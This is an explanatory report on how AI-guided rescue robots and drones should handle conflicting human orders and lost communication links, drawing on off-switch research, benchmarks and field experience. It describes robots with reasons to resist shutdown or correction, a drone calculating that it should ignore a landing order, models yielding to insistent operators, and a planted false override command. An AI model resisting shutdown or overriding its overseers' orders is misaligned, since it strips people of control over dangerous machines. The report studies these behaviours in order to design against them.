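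A language model can help with choosing and adapting, but it does not supply an accurate map or a clear view of the valve. It also adds a source of error, because everyday speech often leaves out details that the model has to guess. Suppose the operator at the apartment block says, "Check the flat on the left, then go back to her." Left could mean the robot's left or the left side of the floor plan. If the model guesses wrong, the robot may search an empty flat and report it clear, and the crew may then cross the missing family's flat off the list. The interface should show the route and flat number on the map before the robot sets off, which takes a few seconds and lets the operator catch the mistake.

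Plain language can also change more than the operator intended. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* found that instructions can alter a model's triage priorities. If one model both directs the robot and helps rank casualties, a remark such as "only tell us about the serious ones" could make it leave out someone with slow internal bleeding. Designers should keep movement orders separate from the triage rules, so that nobody changes those rules by accident during a search.

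Speech is too slow and ambiguous for emergencies, so an operator who can talk to the robot still needs a stop button. Atkeson and colleagues wanted operators to have as few options as possible, with no typing, and suggested that the best interface might be a large green button to go and a much larger red one to stop.

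## What should a robot do when its orders conflict?

A robot can receive clear orders from several people and be unable to follow them all. Suppose the drone at the apartment block finds a man behind the building who is bleeding heavily from the leg, and crews need ten minutes to reach him. A medic tells the drone to stay so that she can talk him through pressing on the wound over its loudspeaker and crews can find him by its light. The search lead orders it to the far end of the rubble, where a neighbour has heard shouting. Then an air coordinator orders it to land because an ambulance helicopter will arrive in four minutes.

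### Four kinds of conflict

The medic, the search lead and the air coordinator have given incompatible orders. Each order makes sense for its sender's job, so the drone's crew needs to know who has the authority to decide.

A new order can also contradict a standing one. Before take-off, the safety officer told the crew to keep the drone away from the building's cracked wing. An hour later, the search lead asked it to look through that wing's windows. She may have cleared this with him, or she may have forgotten his instruction. A new task should normally replace an old one from the same person, but a safety limit should stay in force until someone with authority over it explicitly lifts it.

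Sometimes an order contradicts the robot's evidence. The search lead may call a yard empty and tell the robot to move on while its thermal camera shows a warm shape there. She may know that the shape is a heating vent, or she may not have seen the image. The robot should report the shape before it leaves, because the report takes seconds and the shape could be a person.

An order may also endanger someone, for example if the operator tells the drone to descend onto a spot where its camera shows firefighters. A rule about whose order takes priority doesn't help if nobody has given a contrary order, so the robot needs some other basis for holding back.

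### Who has authority over a drone

Under incident command, the drone's crew has one supervisor, so if that is the search lead, the medic's order is only a request. Aviation rules add another line of authority. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Public Agency UAS Operations and Policy Manual Template* gives the remote pilot in command final authority over the safe conduct of a flight, including the power to change or end it. Under the position standards of the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), drone pilots at wildfires work from the incident's objectives and the leader's intent, within aviation rules. NIFC's *Wildland Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Information and Mission Procedures* adds that they follow the Fire Traffic Area protocol, a shared procedure for aircraft around a fire. Practice may still vary because NWCG (2024) lets each agency decide whether to adopt its drone standards.

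These documents separate authority over the drone's mission from authority over the safety of the flight. They let a pilot refuse the search lead's order because the wind is too strong, but not because he thinks the bleeding man matters more. They were written for human pilots, so designers have to build the same division into any software that flies the drone.

### Six rules for one drone

Following the latest order is easy to program, and it works well when one person changes her mind. When three people give orders, the result depends on who spoke last. If the medic repeats her order after the air coordinator's, the drone stays in the helicopter's path. People would soon learn to keep repeating their orders, and a delayed radio message could cancel a newer order.

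Obeying the highest-ranking person stops others from getting their way by repeating an order, but it works only if everyone who gives orders can be ranked against everyone else. In the Kansas system, the search and medical managers both answer to the task force leader, so neither outranks the other. Rank is also a poor guide to who knows most. If the incident commander didn't know about the helicopter and told the drone to keep searching, obeying her could cause a crash.

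A service could instead allow only one controller at a time, with a formal handover. The outgoing controller would state the drone's task, height, battery level and standing limits. The incoming controller would repeat them and announce that they were taking control. The software would record the change and treat everyone else's orders as requests. This prevents most conflicts, but it fails if the controller is busy or out of contact when the landing order comes. Handing control to the medic would also take time and leave the search lead without a drone. The software should keep a list of standing limits, since any that nobody mentions during the handover can be lost.

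If authority were divided by subject, the air coordinator would control the airspace, the search lead would direct the search and the medic would direct the care of casualties. The drone would then land, because the coordinator's order concerns the airspace. But without the helicopter, the medic and the search lead could both claim authority over the drone, since hovering over the man helps to treat him but also uses up search time. Someone has to decide beforehand who settles such overlaps.

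The robot could also choose the action with the greatest expected benefit. Suppose staying would raise the man's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and moving on would give it a 6% chance of saving someone else. Suppose the drone also estimates a 1% chance that staying in the air would cause a collision, which would kill all four people in the helicopter.

| Choice | Expected lives saved on the ground | Expected deaths in the air | Balance |
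|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| Search on | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| Land | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Based on these figures, the drone would ignore the landing order. But if the true chance of a collision were 3%, landing would be best, and the coordinator is far more likely than the drone to know which figure is right. The calculation also leaves out the helicopter pilot, who is flying in on the assumption that drones land when told to. If drones obeyed only when their own calculations supported the order, the pilot could not rely on clear airspace anywhere.

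A drone that asks what to do and hovers until it gets a reply is doing what the medic wanted and staying in the helicopter's path, even though waiting seems cautious. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes search software that decides whether it can act alone or must ask a person and wait for a reply. Waiting suits a question about a hat found in the woods, where a minute's delay usually does little harm. With a helicopter four minutes away, the drone needs a deadline for the reply and a safe default if none comes.

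A workable design would combine several of these rules. The air coordinator could land the drone at any time, and one named controller would give every other order. If someone's request conflicted with the current task, the software would prompt the controller for a decision, showing a time limit and what it would do if no answer came. It should also check whether the drone could partly follow both orders. In this case, the drone could land on a clear patch near the bleeding man, where its loudspeaker and light would still be useful. The search lead would have to send someone on foot or wait until the helicopter had gone.

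### When a robot has reason to defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked why a robot pursuing a goal would let anyone stop it. In their model, a robot with a plan can act at once, propose the plan to a person and wait, or switch itself off. The plan is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but does not know *U*. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

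If the person always chooses correctly, the robot gains the following by waiting, where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible:

gain from waiting = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's estimates allow for both a good and a bad outcome. This is because the person blocks the plan only when it would do harm, which the robot is also designed to avoid.

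Suppose the drone plans to leave the bleeding man and search elsewhere. It estimates a 70% chance that this will gain 10 points and a 30% chance that it will lose 20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. Waiting for its supervisor to review the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average, because the supervisor would stop the plan whenever it was bad.

Real people make mistakes. The table shows how often the person could choose wrongly before the drone would do better by acting at once.

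| Drone's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An unsure robot should listen to almost anyone, while a very confident one should ignore even a person who is wrong just one time in thirty. Ignoring people is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot can also be confident because its sensors or software are wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that a very uncertain robot defers so much that it is of little use.

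The model depends on several assumptions that would not hold in a disaster. One is that waiting loses no points. In this example, if a delay lost more than 6 points, asking would be a mistake even with a perfect supervisor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how the best strategy changes when there is a penalty for sending a message. Another assumption is that the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

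A more serious objection for rescue work is that the robot and the person often see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when each sees only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational person. The drone can see the man's wound and the coordinator can see the helicopter on her screen, so each may think the other is mistaken. Nobody at a disaster has the full information that would make it always safe for the robot to defer to a rational person.

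Ryan Carey raised another objection, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. If the robot starts with a wrong idea of what people value or how rational they are, it may resist correction even though its designers built it to accept it. Designers therefore need a stop command that works whatever the robot's software has concluded.

### When obedience costs something

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies ordinary orders instead of an off switch. It compares two robots that take a series of orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives a mistaken order. The obedient robot follows every order. The other uses all the orders so far to estimate what she wants, and does whatever would serve that best.

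If a robot acts on what it has learned about the search lead's priorities, and its model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if she ever makes a mistake. Suppose she has sent the drone to check every warm shape for an hour and then, tired, orders it past one. A robot that had learned her priorities would check the shape anyway. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

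The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the operator cares about. In simulations, robots whose models had missing factors obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A drone whose model included casualties and search time but not other aircraft would treat an order to land because of air traffic as a pointless interruption. Irrelevant factors did much less harm. They made the robots more obedient, but the robots still did better than one that always obeyed.

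Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each one. If the model often cannot, the robot keeps obeying. This helped in the simulations, but a crew at a disaster may give only a few orders of any one kind, and an unusual factor such as a helicopter may not come up among the first ten. For now, the researchers recommend that robots err on the side of obedience.

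### Serving several people

Both models include only one person, so they cannot be used to decide whether the drone should help the medic or the search lead. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to a robot that serves several people who want different things and tries to maximise their total benefit. If the robot learns what people want from what they tell or show it, each of them has a reason to mislead it. The medic could keep the drone by saying that the man will die within minutes, whether or not she believes it.

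Gibbard's theorem implies that, when there are more than two options, any fixed rule for combining people's choices either lets one person decide everything or sometimes rewards someone for misrepresenting what they want. One way to address this is to watch what people do when their choices require them to give something up. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that if people earn enough of the benefit through their own work, that work reveals their preferences. For example, a medic who has already sent half her team towards a bleeding man gives better evidence of his condition than one who only repeats her request for help.

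People may also want the same thing but disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a robot whose policy is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off, each judged by their own beliefs. Such a robot can give each person's goals a fixed weight if everyone starts with the same beliefs, but if their beliefs differ, it has to shift weight towards whoever predicted events better.

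For example, the search lead might think there is an 80% chance that someone is at the far end of the rubble, while the medic thinks it is 20%. Their goals start with equal weight. If the drone finds someone there, the search lead's goals then count four times as much as the medic's. Both could have agreed to this beforehand, since each expected to gain from it. But it would be an odd way to run a rescue, because correctly guessing where one person was does not make the search lead a better judge of who needs help next.

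The medic and the search lead both want to save as many people as possible. Most of their disagreement would probably go away if the search lead knew how badly the man was bleeding and the medic knew about the shouting. A robot that passes on such facts quickly may help more than one that tries to weigh people's wishes.

### Reporting, refusing and overriding

A robot that reports a concern leaves the decision with the person. A robot that refuses does not carry out the order, though the person can still get the job done another way. A robot that overrides someone acts against their decision or prevents them from carrying it out. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) similarly distinguishes between asking for clarification, ignoring an order (as a guide dog does when told to cross a dangerous road), and taking back control from the person.

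What counts as refusal depends partly on the machine. A ground robot that refuses to enter a room stays where it is, but a drone that refuses to land keeps occupying the airspace, so it has overridden the air coordinator.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts an order:

- Does it know how to do the task?
- Is it physically able to?
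- Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
- Does the person's role oblige it to obey?
- Would the task break any ethical or social rule?

One software system reserves some orders for an "administrator" and accepts the rest from any supervisor. A rescue service could use the same method to let only certain people lift a safety limit. The system's rules don't require a robot to obey an order that might harm anyone, including itself.

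In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk off the edge of a surface. The robot refused because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot replied that walking ahead was unsafe. It walked forward after the person promised to catch it.

The demonstration shows that software can refuse an order for a stated reason and then change its answer, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand for a few simple situations. Almost any order at a disaster might harm someone, so the safety rule would let a rescue robot refuse nearly everything. The rules also create an obligation to every supervisor without ranking their orders. Finally, the robot accepted the promise without checking it. If an operator tells a drone that the firefighters below have moved, the drone should check that the area is clear before it descends.

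Someone should be able to overrule a robot's refusal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) holds that the user should be able to override the machine's objection through a chain of command and make it carry out the order. In rescue work, the override should come from a named person who has heard the robot's reason for refusing. Otherwise an operator who gave a mistaken order could force it through by repeating it.

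*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) describes the guide dog's position more formally, with a helper who sees dangers that the person giving orders cannot. The helper can prevent harm and, if a safe route exists, still get the person to the goal. But the model assumes that safe and dangerous places stay the same, which is not true when rubble shifts.

The wording of a refusal also matters, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in a review. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) reports how people rated a robot's responses in short written scenarios, such as a supervisor telling it to lift a crate above its weight limit. People trusted the robot most when it refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley. In a simulation based partly on those ratings, blocking dangerous actions eliminated unsafe obedience, while training robots to stay within a limit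 on violations made them more cautious and less productive. The ratings concern imagined workplaces, but offering an alternative makes sense at a disaster too, because it gives the operator something to approve. A robot told to land on a occupied spot could reply, "People below, can land 20 metres east."

The robot should report concerns freely, because a short report is little burden. It should refuse an order only when the action would probably injure someone and holding back would be less dangerous. It should not override an order to stop or land.

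### Tests of conflicting orders

Recent experiments have mostly tested language models on office work and programming. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models requests from people of different rank, such as a chief executive who wanted to halt a project and an engineer who wanted to continue it. The models had to identify which requests were valid under the hierarchy and the organisation's overall goals. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and models lost marks for accepting invalid requests and for rejecting valid ones. Gemini-3-Pro scored 97.3 and the small Llama-3-8B scored 14.8. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but GPT-5.4 scored only 74.4.

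The best of these scores show that a model can apply a clear hierarchy to a short list of requests, but more ranks make this harder. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 levels of priority, and even the best models passed fewer than half of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since a model failed a task if it broke any instruction in force. But accuracy also fell by more than 8% for some leading models when only the format of the labels changed, which should have made no difference.

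Without clear labels, the order of conflicting instructions can determine which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 openly available models. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models that followed either one chose the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions came from different sources in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one. If such a model flew the drone, whether it obeyed the medic or the search lead could depend on whether the radio software had joined their messages. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged, so an operator would seldom learn of the conflict.

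*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse dangerous orders, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, when they control a robot. Seven models refused 73% of these orders in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six models that directed the position of a real robot's grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. Sometimes the model misidentified the object, and sometimes it named the object correctly but did not identify the danger.

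*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless-sounding orders in scenes that contained a hazard, such as putting everything that needs cooling in a fridge when one item is a Salmonella culture. Across six models, the rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated robot arm. All of the increase came from the three openly available models, with no measurable change in the three closed ones. Sun and colleagues found a large drop in refusals among closed models, but with different tasks and prompts, so it is unclear why the results differ.

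In 73% of the dangerous episodes, the model flagged the hazard before it acted. Models also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat, even though the operator had added no information about the hazard. A rescue robot may therefore display a warning and still go ahead. Designers should put the most important limits in separate software that the language model cannot change.

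*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a single run with a real drone in which the language model refused a planted, false "system override" order within ten seconds, without starting the motors. The drone also had a radio kill switch that worked independently of the model, which is better protection than one successful refusal.

Rescue research offers very little direct evidence on conflicting orders, because researchers usually design rescue systems for one person in charge. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) gives a group of drones a single operator. In the simulated forest search in *UAVGENT* (2026), one officer gives the orders and all the drones gather around the missing person once they find them, so nobody asks for a drone elsewhere. Research on home robots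 is a little more relevant. *COMMET* (2025) includes cases in which a second person gives a robot commands mid-task, but a household robot usually has time to stop and ask. A fire service could learn more from its own exercises, by having a medic, a search lead and an air coordinator give a drone contradictory orders and timing how long the drone takes to clear a helicopter's path.

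## What should a robot do when it loses contact?

The ground robot in the basement may lose contact with all its operators, and it then has to act on whatever they told it beforehand. Experience at Fukushima and in DARPA's contests suggests that no single fail-safe behaviour, such as stopping or returning to the start, is safe everywhere, although building in just one is the simplest approach.

### How links fail

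Concrete, steel and wet ground weaken radio waves, and a bend in a tunnel blocks the direct path between two antennas. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) for the Subterranean Challenge lists limited line of sight and varying geology among the obstacles to underground communication. Higher frequencies can carry more data but usually pass through walls less well. In the field experiment in *ASAP-MO* (2025), a 5 GHz network had trouble reaching a robot inside buildings, and other Wi-Fi signals there worsened the problem. A lower-bandwidth setup at 915 MHz limited how much raw sensor data the robots could send.

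*Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) says that a rescue robot's communication link should work in both directions without interruption or much delay, and usually carry live video. With a delay, the operator still controls the robot but sees old pictures, so the robot has to move in short steps or avoid hazards by itself. Low bandwidth lets only some of the information through.

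How much that matters depends on what the robot needs to send. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes three radios that one Subterranean Challenge team used. The table adds how long each radio would take to send a 100-kilobyte photograph and a 50-byte casualty report, not counting the extra data that any radio link needs.

| Radio's range | Data rate | Photograph | Casualty report |
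|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 megabits a second | 0.02 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Medium | 1 megabit a second | 0.8 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Long | 432 bits a second | 31 minutes | 0.9 seconds |

The long-range radio is nearly useless for pictures, but it could send a casualty's position and a code for "heavy bleeding" in about a second. The team also used it to call back robots that had driven beyond the reach of the medium-range radio.

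When a link fails completely, the robot cannot immediately detect whether the radio has failed or the operator has stopped sending, so its software has to track the time since the last message. The robot also cannot confirm that its last report arrived unless the base station acknowledges it.

### Quince at Fukushima

In April 2011, Japanese engineers wanted to know whether they could control Quince, a small tracked rescue robot, by radio at Fukushima. They tested radios inside a reactor building at Hamaoka, a nuclear plant that was preparing to dismantle the reactor. Koyanagi (2012), in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*, an article on putting disaster robots to practical use, reports that the radios worked only when the two antennas had a clear line of sight. Driving a robot everywhere in the building would have required several hundred new antennas, so the engineers gave Quince about 500 metres of cable,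 which could carry the pictures from its seven cameras.

On 20 October 2011, Quince climbed from the first to the fifth floor of the Unit 2 reactor building, measuring radiation and photographing the area around the fuel pool. As it crossed the third floor on the way back, its cable caught on part of the building, the reel overloaded and the cable broke. Nuclear Engineering International gives the radiation on that floor as 40 millisieverts an hour. Kon reports in *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* that this was too high for workers to retrieve the robot.

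When Quince lost its link, its software stopped every motor within one second, as its engineers intended, so the robot could not run out of control. But it could not return by itself, and it stayed on the third floor.

In Chiba Institute of Technology's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, the developers called for a fully automatic cable reel, warnings on the operator's screen and a second robot that could help the first one return. The two replacement robots that went to Fukushima in February 2012 each had a radio as well as a cable. If one lost its cable connection, the operator would drive the other close enough for their radios to connect, then control both through the working cable. Because that cable would have to carry data for both robots, the software would cut each robot's functions to the minimum needed to get out.

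This plan is consistent with the Hamaoka tests because it uses radio only over the short distance where radio works. Another company's robot at Fukushima carried the same system. Chiba Institute of Technology's *過酷災害対応ロボットRosemary* (2012) reports that the team had again surveyed Unit 2 from the first floor to the fifth by 13 June 2012. The log records no rescue on that mission, so it is evidence that the new robots could do the survey, but not that the rescue plan works.

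An operator of American robots at Fukushima had already reached a similar conclusion. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reports that his team always sent its robots in pairs so that one could support the other. The article adds that one robot can extend the other's range by relaying its signal. Cables were also a risk, and a truck driver from outside the team once nearly cut one by driving over it.

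Other robots at Fukushima have been lost as Quince was. Asama (2024), a University of Tokyo roboticist, lists communication failures among the direct causes of robot losses there, along with operating mistakes and radiation damage. Cables still cause trouble at the plant. In February 2024, a snake-like robot could not reach its destination because its cable did not feed out properly, and TEPCO (2024), the plant's owner, had to postpone a drone flight planned for the same day.

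### The poor links in the Robotics Challenge

DARPA degraded the radio links in its Robotics Challenge to stop operators from controlling every movement. At the trials in December 2013, a device switched each link between a good and a bad mode every 60 seconds. Communications of the ACM reports that the best-performing half of the robots still made substantial progress while the links were bad.

*On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) reports that the effect on teams was nevertheless greater than expected. Several teams had apparently not realised that a slower link creates a queue. If a robot keeps sending one megabit a second after its link has dropped to a tenth of that, 54 of its 60 megabits are still waiting after a minute. A new picture would take another nine minutes to arrive, so the operator would be steering by pictures of a place the robot had left.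 Software can prevent this by discarding old pictures and sending only the latest one.

At the 2015 finals, DARPA used different limits for the indoor tasks. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment, describes two links. A fast link carried pictures from the robot in bursts of exactly one second, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds on a schedule the teams did not know. The blackouts became shorter during a run and ended after 45 minutes. A second link stayed on throughout and carried commands and basic data in both directions, but at no more than 9,600 bits a second. A test message took about 1.25 seconds to reach the robot and return.

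Some teams made each complete set of pictures and 3D data small enough to send in a third of a second and sent three sets every second, so at least one would fit into any burst. Others sent small test messages on the fast link to detect when it opened, then used the slow link to ask the robot for its data. This worked only if they kept the slow link almost empty. *NimbRo Rescue* instead describes placing a separate computer on the robot's side of the degraded link. The robot could send everything to this computer over a fast but unreliable radio connection, and the computer stored the data and passed it on when it could.

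IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data, and suggested that they were more autonomous. That is plausible, although the strongest teams may have been better at both robotics and networking. The contest also had a real communications failure in addition to its artificial ones. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, WPI-CMU lost communications for at least six minutes in an area where DARPA had promised full service. The team advised preparing for the worst case.

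The slow link was never deliberately shut off, so an operator could normally still send "stop" or "move forward two inches". The finals therefore tested how robots cope with too little information, and they provide much less evidence about a robot that nobody can reach.

### Measured experience underground

The Subterranean Challenge came closer to that situation. In its September 2021 final, teams sent robots through tunnels, caves and an urban underground area to find up to 40 objects, including mock survivors, in 60 minutes. Each team had one supervisor outside who could communicate with its robots. Teams scored a point for an object only after their base station reported it, so a robot that lost contact before passing on its finds might earn nothing for them.

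Many teams dropped small radio relays along the way. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes four-legged robots that dropped relays on the supervisor's command, and a rover connected to the base by optical fibre. CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, first tried to build one long chain of relays. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that each hop in the team's original design halved the bandwidth. At that rate, 50 megabits a second would fall to about 1.6 after five hops.

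The Australian engineers then began letting robots search beyond radio range and come back once they had gathered enough significant information, though they still dropped relays. A robot could return alone, or several could agree which of them should go. This is the most useful precedent for a rescue because it treats losing contact as a normal part of the search and gives the robot a reason to restore contact.

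*ACHORD* (2022) reports measurements from another team, CoSTAR, at two underground sites. In four runs, the best-connected exploring robot kept a link to the base for 16 of 60 minutes, 14 of 30, 20 of 30 and 47 of 60. Even in the best run, the robot was out of contact for 13 minutes. The sites differed, so better software may not be the only reason for the later improvement.

CoSTAR's robots built up long queues of data while out of contact, and when one reconnected, the backlog and repeated transmissions clogged the network. A report of a bleeding casualty could get stuck behind several minutes of map data. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (2022) lists features that would prevent this, including detecting when a robot is offline, guaranteeing that messages arrive and sending the important ones first.

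In the contest, a report in the last minute earned the same point as one in the first, and time was used only to break ties. A robot could therefore keep searching with ten unreported finds as long as it returned before the end. In a real rescue, a casualty might die during that delay.

### Stay, go back or carry on

A robot that loses contact can stop where it is. On the ground, this uses little power and keeps the robot from driving into anything, but nobody learns what it has found until somebody reaches it. Some legged robots need power to stand, so a stop that cuts the power could drop one onto a casualty. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, so it needs a second plan. It can land to get out of the way of other aircraft if there is no person, fire or water below.

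A drone returning to launch usually climbs to a set height and flies straight back using satellite positioning. This works well over open ground but badly under a ceiling. A ground robot can instead retrace its route to the last point where it had a signal. At half a metre a second, a robot 60 metres from that point can report in two minutes. But rubble may have blocked the way, or the relay that provided the signal may have failed. The robot should then try earlier points on its route, ending at the entrance.

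Continuing to search makes sense when the operator expected the link to fail, as in a basement, and has set a time for the robot to turn back. The robot also has to keep enough battery for the return trip, with a margin in case it has to take a longer way out.

There are two other ways to try to restore contact. A robot can drop a relay, but it must do so while it still has a signal. CERBERUS's robots waited for a human command to drop theirs, which could not have reached them after the link failed, so rescue robots should also be able to drop a relay automatically when the signal weakens. A second robot can also come within radio range, collect the first one's data and carry it out. The first can then stay with a casualty, but the second is no longer available to search elsewhere.

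Any one of these behaviours can be the wrong choice. The table gives situations that could arise at the apartment block.

| Where the link fails | A reasonable response | A dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in a stairwell | Land | Return to launch, because it would hit the ceiling |
| Drone above firefighters | Return to launch | Land |
| Drone outside, with a helicopter approaching | Land on a clear patch | Hover |
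| Ground robot in a narrow exit, with a crew behind it | Drive clear of the exit | Stop |
| Ground robot beside someone bleeding heavily | Go back and report | Search on |

A robot therefore has to base its response on where it is and what it is doing. It can do this without understanding the whole emergency. The operator can change the drone's lost-contact response from "return" to "land" before it enters the building, and its software can make the same change when it detects a ceiling.

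### Rules for drones and emergency stops

Aviation rules leave much of this choice to the operator. Part 107, the US rules for small drones, requires the pilot to ensure that the aircraft poses no undue hazard after a loss of control for any reason, but does not prescribe hovering, landing or returning. European Union product rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. A drone could comply with either set of rules and still leave a casualty's position unreported, because they address danger from the aircraft.

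Drone teams in DARPA's Triage Challenge had to follow Part 107. DARPA also told them to make small drones land in place if they lost contact indoors, because returning to the launch point was likely to end in a crash. A drone that landed on the course could not take off again during that run, so teams accepted losing it to avoid a worse accident.

DARPA had separate rules for a stop signal. Ground robots had to freeze within 30 seconds and stay still until an operator resumed control. Drones had to hover or return to launch. Those not intended for use in buildings could land where they were only if the operator told them to. DARPA's staff controlled a second stop system, which paused ground robots without cutting the power that some needed to stay upright. Robots over 10 kilograms also needed a large red button that stopped them within five seconds.

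A robot should respond differently to a stop signal and a lost link. A stop signal means someone has seen a danger and wants the robot to stay still, whereas a lost link may mean only that the robot has turned a corner. If a robot receives a stop signal and then loses its link, it should stay stopped. Otherwise its lost-link program could drive it back through the place where the safety officer saw a wall move. Under DARPA's rules, if a team's safety officer triggered a stop, only the human supervisor could authorise and carry out the reset.

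The team's wireless stop worked only on robots within radio range, so a robot's limits have to be set before it loses contact. DARPA gave teams boundary coordinates and a maximum height to program in before flying. Such a boundary relies on satellite positioning, which does not work in a basement. There, the operator would have to mark the forbidden doors and rooms on the robot's map, and the robot would have to stop if it could no longer determine its position reliably.

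### Report now or search on?

Suppose the ground robot in the basement has found a casualty but has no signal. It can go back and report now, or search the remaining rooms first, which would delay the report by 12 minutes. The battery will not last for a second trip, so if the robot goes back now, it cannot search those rooms later. If it searches them first, there is a 20% chance that it would find someone else and raise that person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. These figures are invented.

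Searching on gains 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 expected lives. What it loses depends on how fast the first casualty is getting worse.

| First casualty's loss of survival chance | Lives lost by a 12-minute delay | Lives gained by searching on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a minute | 0.36 | 0.10 | Go back |
| 0.2 points a minute | 0.024 | 0.10 | Search on |

The two choices are equal when the casualty loses about 0.83 points a minute. By the same calculation, for the same possible gain, the delay must be shorter than 3.3 minutes in the first case and 50 minutes in the second.

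The robot will rarely know how fast the casualty is losing points. Suppose the loss is 3 points a minute if the casualty is bleeding heavily and 0.2 points a minute otherwise, and the robot can only estimate the chance of heavy bleeding. It should go back if that chance is above 23%. A robot that waited until it was fairly sure of heavy bleeding would often make the wrong choice, and the haemorrhage detectors from the Triage Challenge were not good enough to provide that confidence.

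The robot might also fail to return. Suppose that without its report nobody would find the first casualty in time, which would lower that person's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. Even if that casualty is stable, continuing the search is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the robot in the remaining rooms is below about 16%. The losses of Quince and of the radio-controlled robot at the World Trade Center show that this can happen, but two cases are too few to estimate the chance of losing a robot in another basement.

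Two changes to the example can reverse its conclusion. If no crew could reach the first casualty for another 20 minutes, a report 12 minutes later might not reduce the person's chance of survival, even if they were bleeding. If the battery allowed a second trip, going back would only postpone the rest of the search. With a 10-minute round trip and a possible second casualty whose chance of survival falls by one percentage point a minute, postponing would lose 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 expected lives. That is slightly less than the 0.024 lost by delaying the report on a stable first casualty, so the robot should go back first whether that casualty is stable or bleeding.

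### Orders to give beforehand

Only people outside the basement know many of these facts, if anyone knows them. The operator knows when a crew will be free, the safety officer knows which walls are moving, and the medical manager can say which injuries cannot wait. They have to give the robot orders based on that knowledge before it goes in.

The first order sets time limits. Quince's one-second limit works for stopping a moving robot, since a brief stop does little harm. It is far too short for abandoning a search, because links often return after a few seconds. The robot could stop after one second and start its lost-link plan after 30 seconds. It also needs a latest time to turn back, based on its battery and on how long a casualty it has already found can wait.

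Permission to enter an area should also have a time limit. If the safety officer closes the basement while the robot is out of contact, the robot will not receive the order. She can reduce this problem by having the permission expire, for example at 20:30, unless she renews it. Prohibitions should not expire, so that losing contact never opens a closed area.

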